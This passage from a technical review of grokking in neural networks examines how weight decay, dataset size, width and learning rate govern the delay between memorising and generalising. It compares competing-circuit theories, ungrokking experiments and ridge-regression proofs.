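The threshold λ_MG in Theorem A1 does not depend on run length, so a boundary that moves with further training cannot be λ_MG. Verma gives a second formula that includes run length and treats the lower boundary as the smallest weight decay at which the network generalises before training ends. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* also includes the number of updates among its conditions for generalising at a given learning rate and weight decay.

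Even at the same λ and learning rate, the delay varies widely between experiments. In Verma's setting, an epoch should be about ten updates, with about 4,700 training pairs in batches of 512. Verma's 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 are then about 11,000 updates, compared with Xu's 98,000. This ninefold difference may come from the networks' different depths and sizes, or from Xu's having to learn two operations.

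Xu's three-task runs complicate the model. In one run at λ = 1, the network generalised on multiplication after 17,900 updates, on the sum of two squares after 24,800 and on addition after 30,500. For 12,600 updates, it had a general rule for multiplication but not for addition. A competition model of this network would need several candidate solutions between M and G that generalise on some tasks but not others.

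### Data, width and learning rate

Kataria fitted a formula for the number of updates T until a network generalises:

T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64),

where H is the width of the layers and D is the share of the table used for training. The standard errors of the exponents are 0.10, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05, in the same order. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in log T, or 82% with terms for how the settings affect each other.

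According to the formula, doubling the training data makes a network generalise about four times sooner. Doubling λ speeds up generalisation by a factor of about 1.6, doubling the learning rate by 1.4, and doubling the width by only 1.2. Kataria concludes that the amount of training data matters most.

That ranking depends on comparing the effects of doubling each variable. Weight decay can easily change by a factor of 30, as it does in this sweep, while the share of data used for training cannot exceed 100%. Over the ranges Kataria tested, the formula gives an 11-fold speed-up from adding data, 9-fold from raising weight decay, 5.5-fold from changing the learning rate and 1.5-fold from changing the width. Weight decay has the strongest rank correlation with T, at −0.52, compared with −0.41 for data.

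The fit leaves out the 59 runs that completed but never generalised. Fewer runs succeeded at weak weight decay, so some of the slowest cases are missing, which could make the effect of λ look smaller than it is. Kataria also fitted a survival model, which can include such runs, and found effects in the same directions. Kataria then refitted the formula with the extra terms without any of the runs at one weight decay, and used it to predict their times. The typical error was a factor of about 1.5, but one prediction in ten was off by a factor of more than 3.4.

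With plenty of training data, weight decay had less effect on the time. Kataria interprets this to mean that data and weight decay can partly replace each other in discouraging memorisation. The three-candidate model is consistent with this if memorising more examples takes larger parameters, since its lower threshold then falls as data is added. However, the model cannot predict the exponents because it does not include time.

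### The evidence for collapse

Verma's evidence for the third regime comes mainly from attention. At λ = 10, all heads of the small transformer had identical attention patterns. One would expect this if the parameters were close to zero, because each head would then spread its attention evenly over the symbols available to it.

Similar heads are not enough to identify a collapsed network. Verma measures the similarity of two heads with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. In successful runs at λ = 1, the average reached 0.995 around the time the network generalised, before the heads became more varied again. Training loss and training accuracy are more direct signs of collapse. Verma states that the link from low complexity to identical attention is empirical.

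The upper boundary is also much less certain than the lower one. Verma places it at about λ = 5, but did not fit a curve to success rates. Another estimate, λ = 4, comes from a formula for how different the heads become during training. Verma fitted that formula to the runs with four operations, whose weight decays stop at 0.07, so the estimate is nearly 60 times the largest weight decay in those runs. Kataria's MLPs still almost always generalised at λ = 3, which is consistent with an upper boundary above that value. Xu did not go beyond λ = 1.

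A larger transformer failed at a much lower weight decay. Verma compared networks with 0.82, 19 and 85 million parameters at λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with ten seeds per combination. At λ = 1 the small network generalised reliably, but the largest network's attention heads had become identical by epoch 3,000.

The competition model gives a possible explanation. Its upper threshold is roughly the loss of C divided by the complexity of G. If the parameters in both networks are typically about the same size, the network with 100 times as many parameters has about 100 times the squared norm, so its upper threshold is about 100 times lower.

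But Verma used the same learning rate for all sizes, and a rate that suits a small transformer can ruin the training of a large one. If the learning rate caused the failure, the largest network should also fail to fit its training data at λ = 0.01, whereas it should fit the data there if weight decay was the cause.

### The speeds of memorising and generalising

Network size also affects whether there is a memorising phase. Song and Ye measured memorisation time and generalisation time for small transformers of different sizes. Memorisation time is the number of epochs a network needs to fit 99% of a set of random labels with the same information content as the real training data. Generalisation time is the number it needs to reach 99% accuracy on held-out examples of modular division. They proposed that grokking begins at the network size where memorising becomes faster than generalising.

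Both times shrink as networks grow. Doubling the number of parameters roughly halves the generalisation time. The memorisation time is about 12e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the fraction of the network's storage capacity that the labels would fill. This formula gives about 3,100 epochs for f = 0.5 and about 190 for f = 0.25. Memorising is therefore still very slow in networks that are only just large enough to do it.

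In the main experiment, Song and Ye used λ = 1, ten primes from 97 to 139 and ten seeds per setting. Ranking the primes by the predicted network size at which grokking begins gave almost the same order as ranking them by the observed size, with a rank correlation of 0.988. In the original version of *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, Song and Ye described the two sizes as close, but in the revised version they report that grokking typically begins in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. They also caution that the generalisation time and the observed delay come from the same training runs, so the comparison does not test an independent forecast.

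Song and Ye ran a harder test with larger primes. The fitted formulas imply that memorising never becomes the faster process above p ≈ 168, so no network size should show a delay in every seed. Sizes that showed a delay in every seed became rarer as p grew, and there were none at p = 193, 197 or 199. However, Song and Ye found five cases at p = 173, 181 and 191, where the formulas predict none.

The weight-decay sweep gives weaker support. Song and Ye tried seven values of λ from 0 to 3 with six primes, but could determine both the predicted and the observed size in only 19 of the 42 combinations. Across these 19, the rank correlation between the two sizes was 0.806, but grokking typically began in networks 63% smaller than predicted. The error also varied with weight decay, from 78% at λ = 0.01 to 60% at λ = 0.3. At λ = 0.3 all six primes were usable and the predictions ranked them correctly,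 while λ = 1 had only one usable prime and λ = 3 had none. Adding the predicted size to an estimate based on the prime and the weight decay did not detectably improve it. The sweep therefore does not establish that the two speeds predict the onset of grokking at each weight decay.

The main experiment matters more for the competition model. All the networks in that experiment had the same weight decay, yet some memorised first and others learned the rule without memorising first. Theorem A1 leaves out learning speed, so it cannot be used to predict which solution appears first.

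### Losses and complexities of the three candidates

The order of the outcomes agrees with Theorem A1, but a simpler account that doesn't compare penalised costs predicts the same order. Very weak weight decay changes the parameters too slowly to matter before the run ends, and very strong weight decay keeps them too small to fit anything. One could test the competition model against this account by measuring the losses and complexities of M, G and C, calculating the two thresholds, and comparing them with a sweep. None of these studies did this. Kataria lists deriving the boundary from the relative complexity of memorising and generalising solutions as an open question.

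Kataria's measurements of parameter norms come closest. They cover 20 runs, 14 of which had a clear delay between fitting the training data and generalising. In all 14, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it first memorised. The median ratio of the later norm to the earlier one was 0.42, or a fall of about 82% in the squared norm.

This agrees with the assumption that G is less complex than M, but does not measure the difference between them. The norm was already falling steadily while the networks were still memorising, so part of the reduction came from the memorising solution shrinking. Kataria also did not report the losses needed to calculate λ_MG.

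*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports runs on modular arithmetic in which networks trained without weight decay generalised even though their parameter norm grew throughout training. The paper concludes that grokking does not require the norm to fall. This counts against the claim that shrinking parameters always cause the switch. It leaves the assumed order of complexities open, because a growing norm does not show that the rule needs larger parameters than memorising does at the same training loss.

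Training on random labels is a way to measure M separately. Verma trained 15 networks on random labels, but used them as a baseline for the attention measurements. A full weight-decay sweep on random labels would give the loss and complexity of M at each λ, and would test whether the networks go directly from memorising to collapse, as the model predicts.

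## Two competing circuits trained by gradient descent

Theorem A1 compares solutions that already exist, whereas an earlier account describes how a memorising and a generalising solution develop inside the same network as gradient descent strengthens one and weakens the other. Weight decay also drives the switch to the generalising solution in this account, but which solution the network ends up with depends on the number of training examples, not on the strength of the weight decay.

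Nanda and colleagues sketched the argument, as speculation, in an appendix to their study of modular addition. They reasoned that the complexity of memorising grows with the training set while the complexity of a rule stays constant, so the two must cross at some number of examples. They also pointed out that a fair comparison holds the training loss fixed. Even at perfect training accuracy, larger parameters lower the loss while weight decay pushes parameters to shrink, so every solution settles where these two effects balance.

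The measurements fit this explanation. The rotation rule grew steadily inside the network while test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy jumped only later, during a clean-up period in which weight decay removed the memorising parts.

Later in 2023, Varma and colleagues turned the argument into a theory, with a simulation, a theorem and four predictions that they then tested.

### Efficiency and the three ingredients

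In this theory, a circuit gives every possible answer a score. The network turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so wider gaps between scores mean more confidence. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small parameters. To compare circuits, they scale them to the same average score, and the one with the smaller parameter norm P is more efficient.

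Their explanation of grokking has three ingredients:

- The network can form a generalising circuit G as well as a memorising circuit M, and both do well on the training data.
- G is more efficient than M.
- Gradient descent learns G more slowly than M.

M therefore appears first and brings the training loss close to zero. As G forms, the network can keep the same scores on its training examples with smaller parameters by relying more on G and less on M. Gradient descent makes this shift gradually, and test accuracy rises once G outweighs M.

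### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that these ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which G and M are fixed lookup tables for a task with 113 possible answers. On a training example, both tables give the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0. On a test example, G still gives the right answer a 1, while M gives a 1 to a wrong answer. The network multiplies G's scores by a weight w_G and M's scores by a weight w_M, then adds the results. Training changes only these two weights.

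The right answer to a training example then scores w_G + w_M, and the penalised cost is

J = ln(1 + 112e^(−(w_G + w_M))) + λ(P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² w_M^(2/κ)).

The first term is the training loss, which depends only on the sum of the two weights. The second is λ times the squared parameter norm. Its form comes from plain networks with κ layers, in which multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Making a circuit's output w times stronger therefore requires multiplying its parameter norm by w^(1/κ).

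On test examples the two tables disagree, and the loss before the penalty is

ln(1 + (111 + e^(w_M))e^(−w_G)).

To control the speed of learning, Varma and colleagues made each weight the product of two subweights, which gradient descent adjusts separately. The gradient for one subweight is proportional to the other, so a circuit whose subweights both start small learns slowly at first. Both circuits begin with one subweight at 0, and the other is 1 for M and 0.005 for G. In the first update, G's weight therefore grows 1/40,000 (0.005²) as much as M's. All runs use κ = 1.2, λ = 0.005 and η = 0.01.

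| Run | P_G | P_M | Second subweight of G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | Test loss falls long after training loss |
| G less efficient than M | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | Test loss stays high |
| G learned as fast as M | 1 | 2 | 1 | Test loss falls together with training loss |

Only the run with all three ingredients shows grokking. No run left out the generalising circuit, but such a run clearly would not show grokking, because M alone never answers a test example correctly.

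In the full run, G starts to grow noticeably around update 2,500. Solving the equations for the lowest penalised cost with M alone, and then with both circuits, shows what the network gains from the switch.

| | M alone | Best mixture of G and M |
|---|---|---|
| w_M | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| w_G | 0 | 7.2 |
| Training loss | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Parameter norm | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| Penalised cost | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Test loss | 6.8 | 0.08 |

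With M alone, M stops growing when strengthening its output further would raise the penalty on M as fast as it lowers the training loss. A small amount of G adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the remaining gradient of the training loss makes G grow, slowly at first because its subweights are tiny.

Varma and colleagues present the simulation as a check on the three ingredients, not as a quantitative model of real networks, whose circuits are learned mechanisms rather than fixed tables. The simulation also assumes that G is more efficient without explaining why.

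### How the circuits share the output

The best mixture in the simulation still contains some M. Theorem D.4, in the appendix of the same paper, describes when this happens. It assumes that all circuits give identical scores on the training examples, so the training loss depends only on the sum of the weights. For a given sum, the best division is the one that minimises the total of P_i² w_i^(2/κ) over the circuits.

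If κ is 2 or more, the exponent 2/κ is at most 1, so the penalty for adding a given amount of weight to a circuit never increases as the circuit grows. Moving all the weight to the most efficient circuit then always lowers the penalty, so that circuit ends up with all of it.

If κ is below 2, each addition to a circuit costs more than the last, so a large amount of G plus a little M is cheaper than G alone. At the optimum, a small addition costs the same in every circuit. This means that P_i² w_i^((2−κ)/κ) has the same value for all of them, which gives

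w_i ∝ P_i^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

With κ = 1.2 the exponent is −3. M has twice the norm of G in the simulation, so G gets 2³ = 8 times the weight. The mixture's squared norm is about 8% below that of G alone at the same output. The balance depends strongly on κ:

| κ | Weight of G relative to M when P_M = 2P_G |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 64 |
| 1.8 | About 262,000 |
| 2 or more | M has no weight |

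Taken literally, the formula puts every plain network with two or more layers in the last row. But real circuits may share parameters, and a transformer does not scale as neatly as a plain network. Varma and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see whether real networks would mix the two circuits.

### The critical dataset size

G owes its advantage to the size of the training set, because P_M grows with the number of training examples D while P_G stays constant. They are equal at the critical dataset size, D_crit:

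P_M(D_crit) = P_G.

Below this size M is more efficient, and above it G is. For κ below 2, Theorem D.4 adds how the balance shifts around this point:

w_G / w_M = (P_M(D) / P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ)).

If P_M is 10% larger than P_G, this ratio is 1.33 for κ = 1.2 and 5.6 for κ = 1.8. A larger κ narrows the range of dataset sizes at which both circuits matter.

Varma and colleagues used this theory to predict two behaviours that they believed were unreported. In ungrokking, a network that has learned the rule continues training on fewer than D_crit of its examples and goes back to memorising. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but ungrokking involves no new examples. In semi-grokking, a network trained on roughly D_crit examples generalises late and only partly, because neither circuit dominates. Semi-grokking requires the two circuits to coexist, which the theory allows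 but does not guarantee.

### Tests on modular addition

The main tests used one-layer transformers trained with AdamW on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible pairs. To measure how much parameter norm memorising requires, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels and attributed the whole norm to M. For G, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those in which the waves of the rotation rule made up more than 95% of the size of the scores. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed.

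As predicted, memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same score when the dataset was larger, and generalising networks did not. But the norms varied widely between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Two networks trained on the same number of examples can therefore have different critical sizes. G probably varies because the rotation rule can use different sets of frequencies, some of which may need a smaller norm than others to produce the same score.

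To study ungrokking, Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they reached 100% test accuracy, then trained them to convergence on a subset of it. Test accuracy depended sharply on the size of the subset. It stayed high with enough examples and fell almost to zero with few, while training accuracy remained perfect. One set of runs used seven sizes from 390 to 1,494 examples with ten seeds each, and networks trained on some intermediate sizes ended with middling test accuracy. The curves of test accuracy against dataset size almost coincided for different weight decays.

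They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, including other modular operations and tables of permutations, with 100,000 updates after the cut. Many networks lost the rule on these tasks too. For most of the tasks, the size at which they lost it did not depend on weight decay.

Semi-grokking was harder to find. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks from scratch at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, which is 12% to 16% of the table and slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six of the 200 runs ended with clearly intermediate test accuracy, 83% in one case. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In one run they chose as an illustration, with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the parameter norm dropped suddenly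 and accuracy reached 100%. They suggest that the network had found a more efficient version of the rule.

Six runs are enough to show that semi-grokking exists, but they give little evidence of how common it is, because some of these networks might have generalised fully with more training.

A more serious difficulty is that the two kinds of experiment give different critical sizes. Networks that had already learned the rule still scored about 70% on the test after their training set was cut to between 800 and 1,000 examples. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples for a similar score. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting point affects which circuits a network finds. In the ungrokking runs, networks that started with the rule also reached a lower training loss than networks trained from random weights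 on the same data, so a run from scratch can end at a solution that is not the best one available.

The network shifts from M to G within a single run. Varma and colleagues split the scores of a randomly chosen network into the part that follows the waves of the rotation rule, which they attributed to G, and the rest, which they attributed to M. Training accuracy was perfect by update 200, when the parameter norm was at its peak. By update 1,500, G's score had exceeded M's and the norm had fallen. Test loss began to drop at around update 3,500, and by update 6,000 the network generalised well. The split is imperfect because both circuits give the right answer a high score on training examples, so some of M's contribution is counted as G's.

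### Why the strength of weight decay drops out

Unlike Theorem A1, the two-circuit model has no lower threshold as long as G is more efficient than M, because G can then match any training loss of M with a smaller norm. Raising λ reduces the total output but does not change each circuit's share. In the simulation, the best total output is 10.3 at λ = 0.0005, 8.2 at λ = 0.005 and 5.8 at λ = 0.05, and G supplies eight ninths of it at all three values.

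The two models rank the training losses differently. Verma treats the losses as fixed, with M's no higher than G's. If circuits can rescale their outputs, each settles at its own balance between loss and norm, and the ranking reverses. With the simulation's values, M alone settles at a training loss of 0.13 and G alone at 0.03, because G needs less norm to produce larger scores. G then has both the lower loss and the lower complexity, and the formula for λ_MG gives a negative number. Nanda and colleagues had argued that a generalising network should settle at a slightly lower training loss than a memorising one, and reported observations that matched.

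Verma's ranking is more plausible when the rule gets some training examples wrong. If a few of the sums had wrong labels, rescaling G would not make it fit them, and M would keep an advantage that only strong enough weight decay could outweigh. But the tables in Verma's experiments contain no such errors, so this cannot explain why those networks memorised at low weight decay, and short runs remain the more likely reason.

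The ungrokking experiments are more direct evidence on the disagreement than sweeps from random weights, because the networks already contain the rule and don't need time to discover it. If the candidates were fixed, as in Theorem A1, networks with weaker weight decay should have lost the rule after a smaller cut to the training set. Varma and colleagues saw no such difference on modular addition and most of the other tasks. This is good evidence against a lower threshold within the range of weight decays they tested, though a threshold could still lie below that range.

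Rescaling does not remove the upper threshold, because a network with very small parameters cannot fit the data whatever circuits it contains. κ has the same role as the number of weights in the chains discussed with Theorem A1. As λ rises, the best output drops abruptly to zero if κ is above 2, but shrinks gradually and never reaches zero if κ is below 2.

### Tests of the theory in 2025 and 2026

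Changing how a network learns can test whether weight decay works by removing surplus parameters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared learning rules on modular addition. Networks trained with backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, grokked under several optimisers. With feedback alignment, which passes errors backwards through fixed random weights, networks fitted the training set, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs.

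The paper's explanation is that many small parameter changes leave the training outputs unchanged, so weight decay can remove the surplus norm in those directions unless the learning signal keeps restoring it. In nine configurations with three seeds each, this surplus at the end of training separated the networks that grokked from those that did not, without overlap. This result supports the role of weight decay in the theory, although it does not measure the norms of M and G separately.

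Efficiency also depends on what the penalty measures. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* reports that if some generalising solution has a property such as sparse weights, a small penalty that favours this property can produce grokking. Nanda and colleagues had tried a penalty on the absolute size of the parameters, which favours sparse weights, and never saw grokking on modular addition. They suspected that this penalty works against the rotation rule, which spreads its computation over many neurons. But they used strengths of 1, 10 and 100, so the penalties may instead have been too strong.

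Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, looked for a critical dataset size in a transformer with only about 12,000 parameters. Ootani trained it on small arithmetic problems with single-digit inputs, such as (ab + cd) mod 10, and counted a run as successful if held-out accuracy reached 70%. As the theory predicts, success rose steeply with dataset size, from none of five runs with 10% of the possible inputs to three with 20% and all five with 40%.

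The effect of the modulus is harder to explain. With 2,000 training examples, all ten of Ootani's runs succeeded modulo 8, but only four of ten did modulo 10. An answer modulo 10 takes slightly more information to store, so memorising should need larger parameters and the critical size should be lower. Nanda and colleagues found a similar pattern at a larger scale. Their networks never generalised when trained on 10% of the table modulo 401, which is about 16,000 examples and more than the whole table modulo 113. Circuit efficiency can explain these results only if the rule needs much larger parameters at a larger modulus. Alternatively, the runs may have been too short. Neither study measured the rule's parameter norm at different moduli.

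Ootani also varied the weight decay. As it increased, the share of successful runs rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero. The rise is consistent with the prediction that the final winner does not depend on λ, because the runs ended after at most 1,500 epochs.

The same problem affects *When Data Falls Short*, which claims to produce grokking below the critical size. Networks trained on 20% of the table modulo 107 did not generalise within 30,000 iterations, but they did when they also learned from the outputs of a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. The paper puts the critical size at 25% of the table because ordinary training failed at or below that share. But Varma and colleagues saw networks generalise with 12% of a similar table after millions of epochs. The 20% share is therefore probably above the critical size as they define it, and the experiment mainly shows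 that a trained network's outputs speed up learning.

The evidence is more mixed outside arithmetic. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites Golechha, who observed grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews at parameter norms outside the range other researchers had expected. Golechha concluded that the norm correlates with grokking but does not cause it. This is a problem for theories in which generalisation begins at a particular norm. Circuit efficiency is a weaker claim about the relative norms of two circuits at the same output.

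Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, found that a language model with 11.5 million parameters learned a rule and then lost it within one training run. The model learned from web text to continue "Sue cried because" with "she". It chose correctly on 94% of held-out prompts of this kind by update 925, but on almost none by update 3,500, although its training data still contained the evidence for the rule. A general preference for "he" had displaced the rule. Because this competitor was a simple pattern in the text rather than a store of individual examples, the result is related to ungrokking but does not replicate it.

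The amount of evidence in the training text did matter. The same rule survived in all nine runs on a collection of simple stories, where supporting examples are much more common. Li and Sreedhar also edited the stories to weaken another rule, using "an" before a vowel. As they turned more of its supporting examples into counterexamples, the model's final accuracy fell step by step from 96% to zero.

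Other results fit less well. Before looking at the counts, Li and Sreedhar registered a theory that a rule survives if the evidence for it outweighs the evidence for its competitor. Both of the theory's predictions about how the rules would rank failed. The idea of a critical amount of data also suggests that the pronoun rule should return once the evidence for it is plentiful, but adding examples of "she" back to the web text did not restore it, even at three times the density that sustained it in the stories. The runs lasted only 4,400 updates, so slow recovery remains possible. The study compares how often the text supports each pattern, not how large the circuits' parameters are, so it tests the idea of a critical amount of data more directly than the idea of efficiency.

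## How weight decay sets the length of the delay

With weak weight decay, a network can still be at a memorising solution simply because the run ended too soon. For linear regression with more parameters than training examples, one can calculate that the required run length is proportional to 1/(ηλ).

### Linear regression with more parameters than examples

Suppose a model has two parameters and outputs θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The right answer is always 0, and the only training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The training loss is ½θ₁², which does not depend on θ₂, so only weight decay changes θ₂, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each update. After t updates, θ₂ has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^t, which is about e^(−ηλt).

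A test example with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 has a squared error of θ₂², which shrinks by e^(−2ηλt). Reaching a target error therefore takes about

t = ln(initial error / target error) / (2ηλ)

updates. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a 10,000-fold reduction takes 9.21/0.0002, or about 46,000 updates. The training error falls just as far in about 4,200 updates, because the gradient of the loss shrinks θ₁ as well. In between, the model fits its training data and fails on the test. With λ = 0.01, the test error needs 460,000 updates, while the training error needs only about 4,600.

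Larger models behave the same way. A linear model with m parameters and n training examples, where m > n, has at least m − n independent directions in which its parameters can move without changing any training output. Only weight decay removes the random initial component along those directions.

### A proof for ridge regression

Statisticians call linear regression with a penalty on the squared length of the parameters ridge regression. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that such a model can fit its training data early, fail on new examples for a long time afterwards, and eventually succeed. The model outputs a weighted sum of m features, and training adjusts the weights θ. Their Theorem 4.2 makes these assumptions:

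- The right answers are a weighted sum of the same features, with weights θ* and no noise.
- No feature vector is longer than b.
- Training starts from independent normal random weights with mean zero and variance ν², and uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate below 1/(λ + b²).
- The number of examples n is at least a constant times b⁴‖θ*‖⁴ ln(1/δ)/ε², where ε is the target error and δ is the accepted chance that the result fails.
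- The number of parameters m exceeds n by at least a constant times the largest of ln(1/δ), ‖θ*‖²/ν² and c/(μν²). Here c is the test error that counts as poor, which must be at least ε, and μ is the smallest mean squared value of the features along any direction.
- λ is at most a constant times the smaller of ε/‖θ*‖² and b√ε/‖θ*‖.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error stays below ε after update t₁, and the test error stays above c until update t₂, where

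t₁ ≤ ln(6b²‖θ₀‖²/ε) / (2ηr)

t₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/μ) + ‖θ*‖)²)] / (4ηλ).

θ₀ stands for the starting weights, and r is the counterpart of μ for the training examples, leaving out directions in which all their features are zero. The limit on t₁ does not contain λ, while the limit on t₂ grows as 1/λ, so a small enough λ makes the delay as long as one likes.

The theorem also guarantees that the test error eventually falls below ε, but it gives no upper limit on how long this takes. Xu and colleagues prove both upper and lower limits for the special case in which every right answer is zero. In that case the test error shrinks in proportion to (1 − ηλ)^(2t), as in the two-parameter example.

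The number of examples, n, must be large enough that little of θ* lies in the unconstrained directions. Weight decay pulls the weights in those directions towards zero, not towards θ*, so the test error would otherwise remain large.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used 100 examples, 1,000 parameters, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and an error threshold of 0.01. For these values, their formulas predict that fitting ends before about update 1,500 and that the model succeeds on the test only after about update 12,000. The measured times varied with each setting as predicted. Both times grew logarithmically with the starting variance, and a smaller training set widened the gap between them by making fitting faster.

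The model could pass the test in this experiment without learning anything about θ*. The true weights have length 1 and the features have a mean squared value of 1/1,000 in each direction, so a model with all weights at zero has a test error of about 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. The delay comes from the time needed to remove the random starting weights. The theorem also covers cases in which the zero model would fail the test.

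The test error in ridge regression declines smoothly, without the plateau and sudden jump seen in grokking on modular addition. Xu and colleagues recovered the plateau by counting a prediction as correct when its squared error is below a threshold. A steady decline in error can therefore look like a sudden change in accuracy. They also trained two-layer nonlinear networks on a task where the correct output was always zero, and the fitting and generalising times depended on the settings in broadly the same way as in ridge regression.

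### Drift along the fitted solutions

In a nonlinear network, the directions that the training data leave free vary with the parameters. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) extends the argument by considering the whole set of parameter settings that fit the data. It studies gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, as the weight decay λ approaches zero.

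Training then has two phases. Over any fixed period, a small enough λ leaves the parameters on almost the same path they would take without weight decay, until they reach a fitted solution. After a time of order 1/λ, they begin to drift noticeably along the set of fitted solutions, in whichever direction within it reduces the parameter norm fastest. A flow time of 1/λ corresponds to 1/(ηλ) updates, or 10,000 with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1.

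For linear regression, the first phase ends at the fitted solution closest to the starting point, and the second ends at the fitted solution with the smallest norm. In general, the drift in the second phase may stop at a point where the norm is only locally smallest.

One of their experiments shows how much this drift can change a solution. The task was to fill in the missing half of a 20 × 20 table of rank 3, meaning three patterns are enough to build it. With λ = 0.001, the training loss was close to zero by time 1, but the completed table contained many spurious patterns. These began to fade around time 100, and by about time 10,000 only the three correct ones remained.

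The proof requires a smooth loss and a smooth surface of fitted solutions, with the loss rising at a minimum rate in every direction away from that surface. It also requires the parameters to stay bounded without weight decay. This condition excludes modular addition with cross-entropy, where the parameters can keep growing after the network fits its training data. Boursier and colleagues leave this case open and do not prove anything about test error.

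### The norm-separation delay law

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for transformers on modular arithmetic:

delay ≈ ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²) / γ,

up to a constant factor. The delay runs from fitting the training data to generalising, θ_mem and θ_post are the parameters of the memorising and generalising solutions, and γ is the rate at which the squared parameter norm shrinks. They set γ = ηλ for plain gradient descent and at least ηλ for AdamW.

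The proof does not establish the formula in general. Its main step shows that weight decay shrinks the squared norm of a memorising network whose loss gradient is zero. This step assumes a smooth loss and a learning rate no larger than λ divided by the loss's greatest curvature. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the curvature can be at most 10. Weaker weight decay lowers this limit, which makes the theorem harder to apply. The matching lower bound on the delay assumes that the norm cannot shrink faster than a fixed multiple of ηλ, which is close to assuming the result.

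The argument also treats the network as linear near its fitted solutions. The sufficient condition for this requires a width far above 2,000 at Truong and colleagues' settings, but their transformers have a width of 128. They instead rely on the good fit of exponential curves to the measured norms.

A further assumption is that test loss stays high until the norm has fallen to that of the generalising solution. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports experiments that count against this. Networks whose norm was held fixed during training still generalised, whether that norm was above or below the usual norm at generalisation, and the time they took depended exponentially on the fixed norm. In this account, the usual norm is just whatever norm weight decay has produced by the time the network generalises.

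Truong and colleagues tested their law on 293 runs. The delay was close to inversely proportional to weight decay (R² = 0.97) and to the learning rate (R² = 0.92), and its correlation with the logarithm of the norm ratio was 0.91. In ten runs on addition modulo 97 with λ = 1, the average delay was 1,000 updates, and the formula gave 1,251 when used with the measured rate of shrinkage and the final norm. But the formula did not predict which of the ten seeds would take longest, as the correlation between predicted and measured delays in their table is about 0.02, although they recorded the times only to the nearest 200 updates.

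For AdamW, they measured γ instead of deriving it. The squared norm approached its final value at a rate of about 1.41ηλ per update, which they interpret as AdamW amplifying the effect of weight decay. However, weight decay alone would shrink the norm at a rate of ηλ and its square at 2ηλ. The measured rate is lower than 2ηλ, so the gradient of the loss seems to slow the shrinkage.

With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at the same learning rate and λ = 1, the networks never fitted the training data, and their parameters shrank almost to zero. This agrees with the competition model, in which a collapsed solution has the lowest penalised loss when weight decay is this strong.

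Kataria's fitted exponents, −0.64 for weight decay and −0.50 for the learning rate, are weaker than the −1 of an inverse law. This may be partly because Kataria's times include the initial fitting, which depends less on weight decay. In Yongzhong Xu's multi-task runs, the product of λ and the time to learn addition stayed between about 8,100 and 9,800 updates for λ from 0.1 to 0.5, which is close to an inverse law. At λ = 1 the product rose to 13,300, as expected if a part of the run with a roughly fixed length starts to take up most of the time.

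### Turning the delay into a deadline

If a run has a fixed length, a delay proportional to 1/λ implies a smallest weight decay at which the network can still generalise in time. Verma derives a formula for it from the parameter norm, which the derivation assumes to approach its final value exponentially:

Ω(t) = Ω∞ + (Ω₀ − Ω∞)e^(−ηκλt).

Here Ω is the norm itself, Ω₀ its starting value and Ω∞ its final value. The constant κ allows for AdamW shrinking the norm at a different rate from plain weight decay. Verma assumes that the network generalises once a fraction p of the excess norm, Ω₀ − Ω∞, has gone. This happens by the end of a run of length T if e^(−ηκλT) is at most 1 − p, so the smallest sufficient weight decay is

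λ = −ln(1 − p) / (ηκT).

Verma fitted κ = 18.6 to one run at λ = 1 and used η = 0.001, T = 20,000 and p = 0.99. These values give λ = 4.605/372 = 0.0124, which lies inside the interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200 measured for the boundary in the main sweep.

The match depends heavily on p:

| Fraction p of the excess norm lost | Smallest λ | Relative to the measured 0.0158 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0019 | 12% |
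| 0.70 | 0.0032 | 21% |
| 0.90 | 0.0062 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 0.0081 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 0.0124 | 78% |

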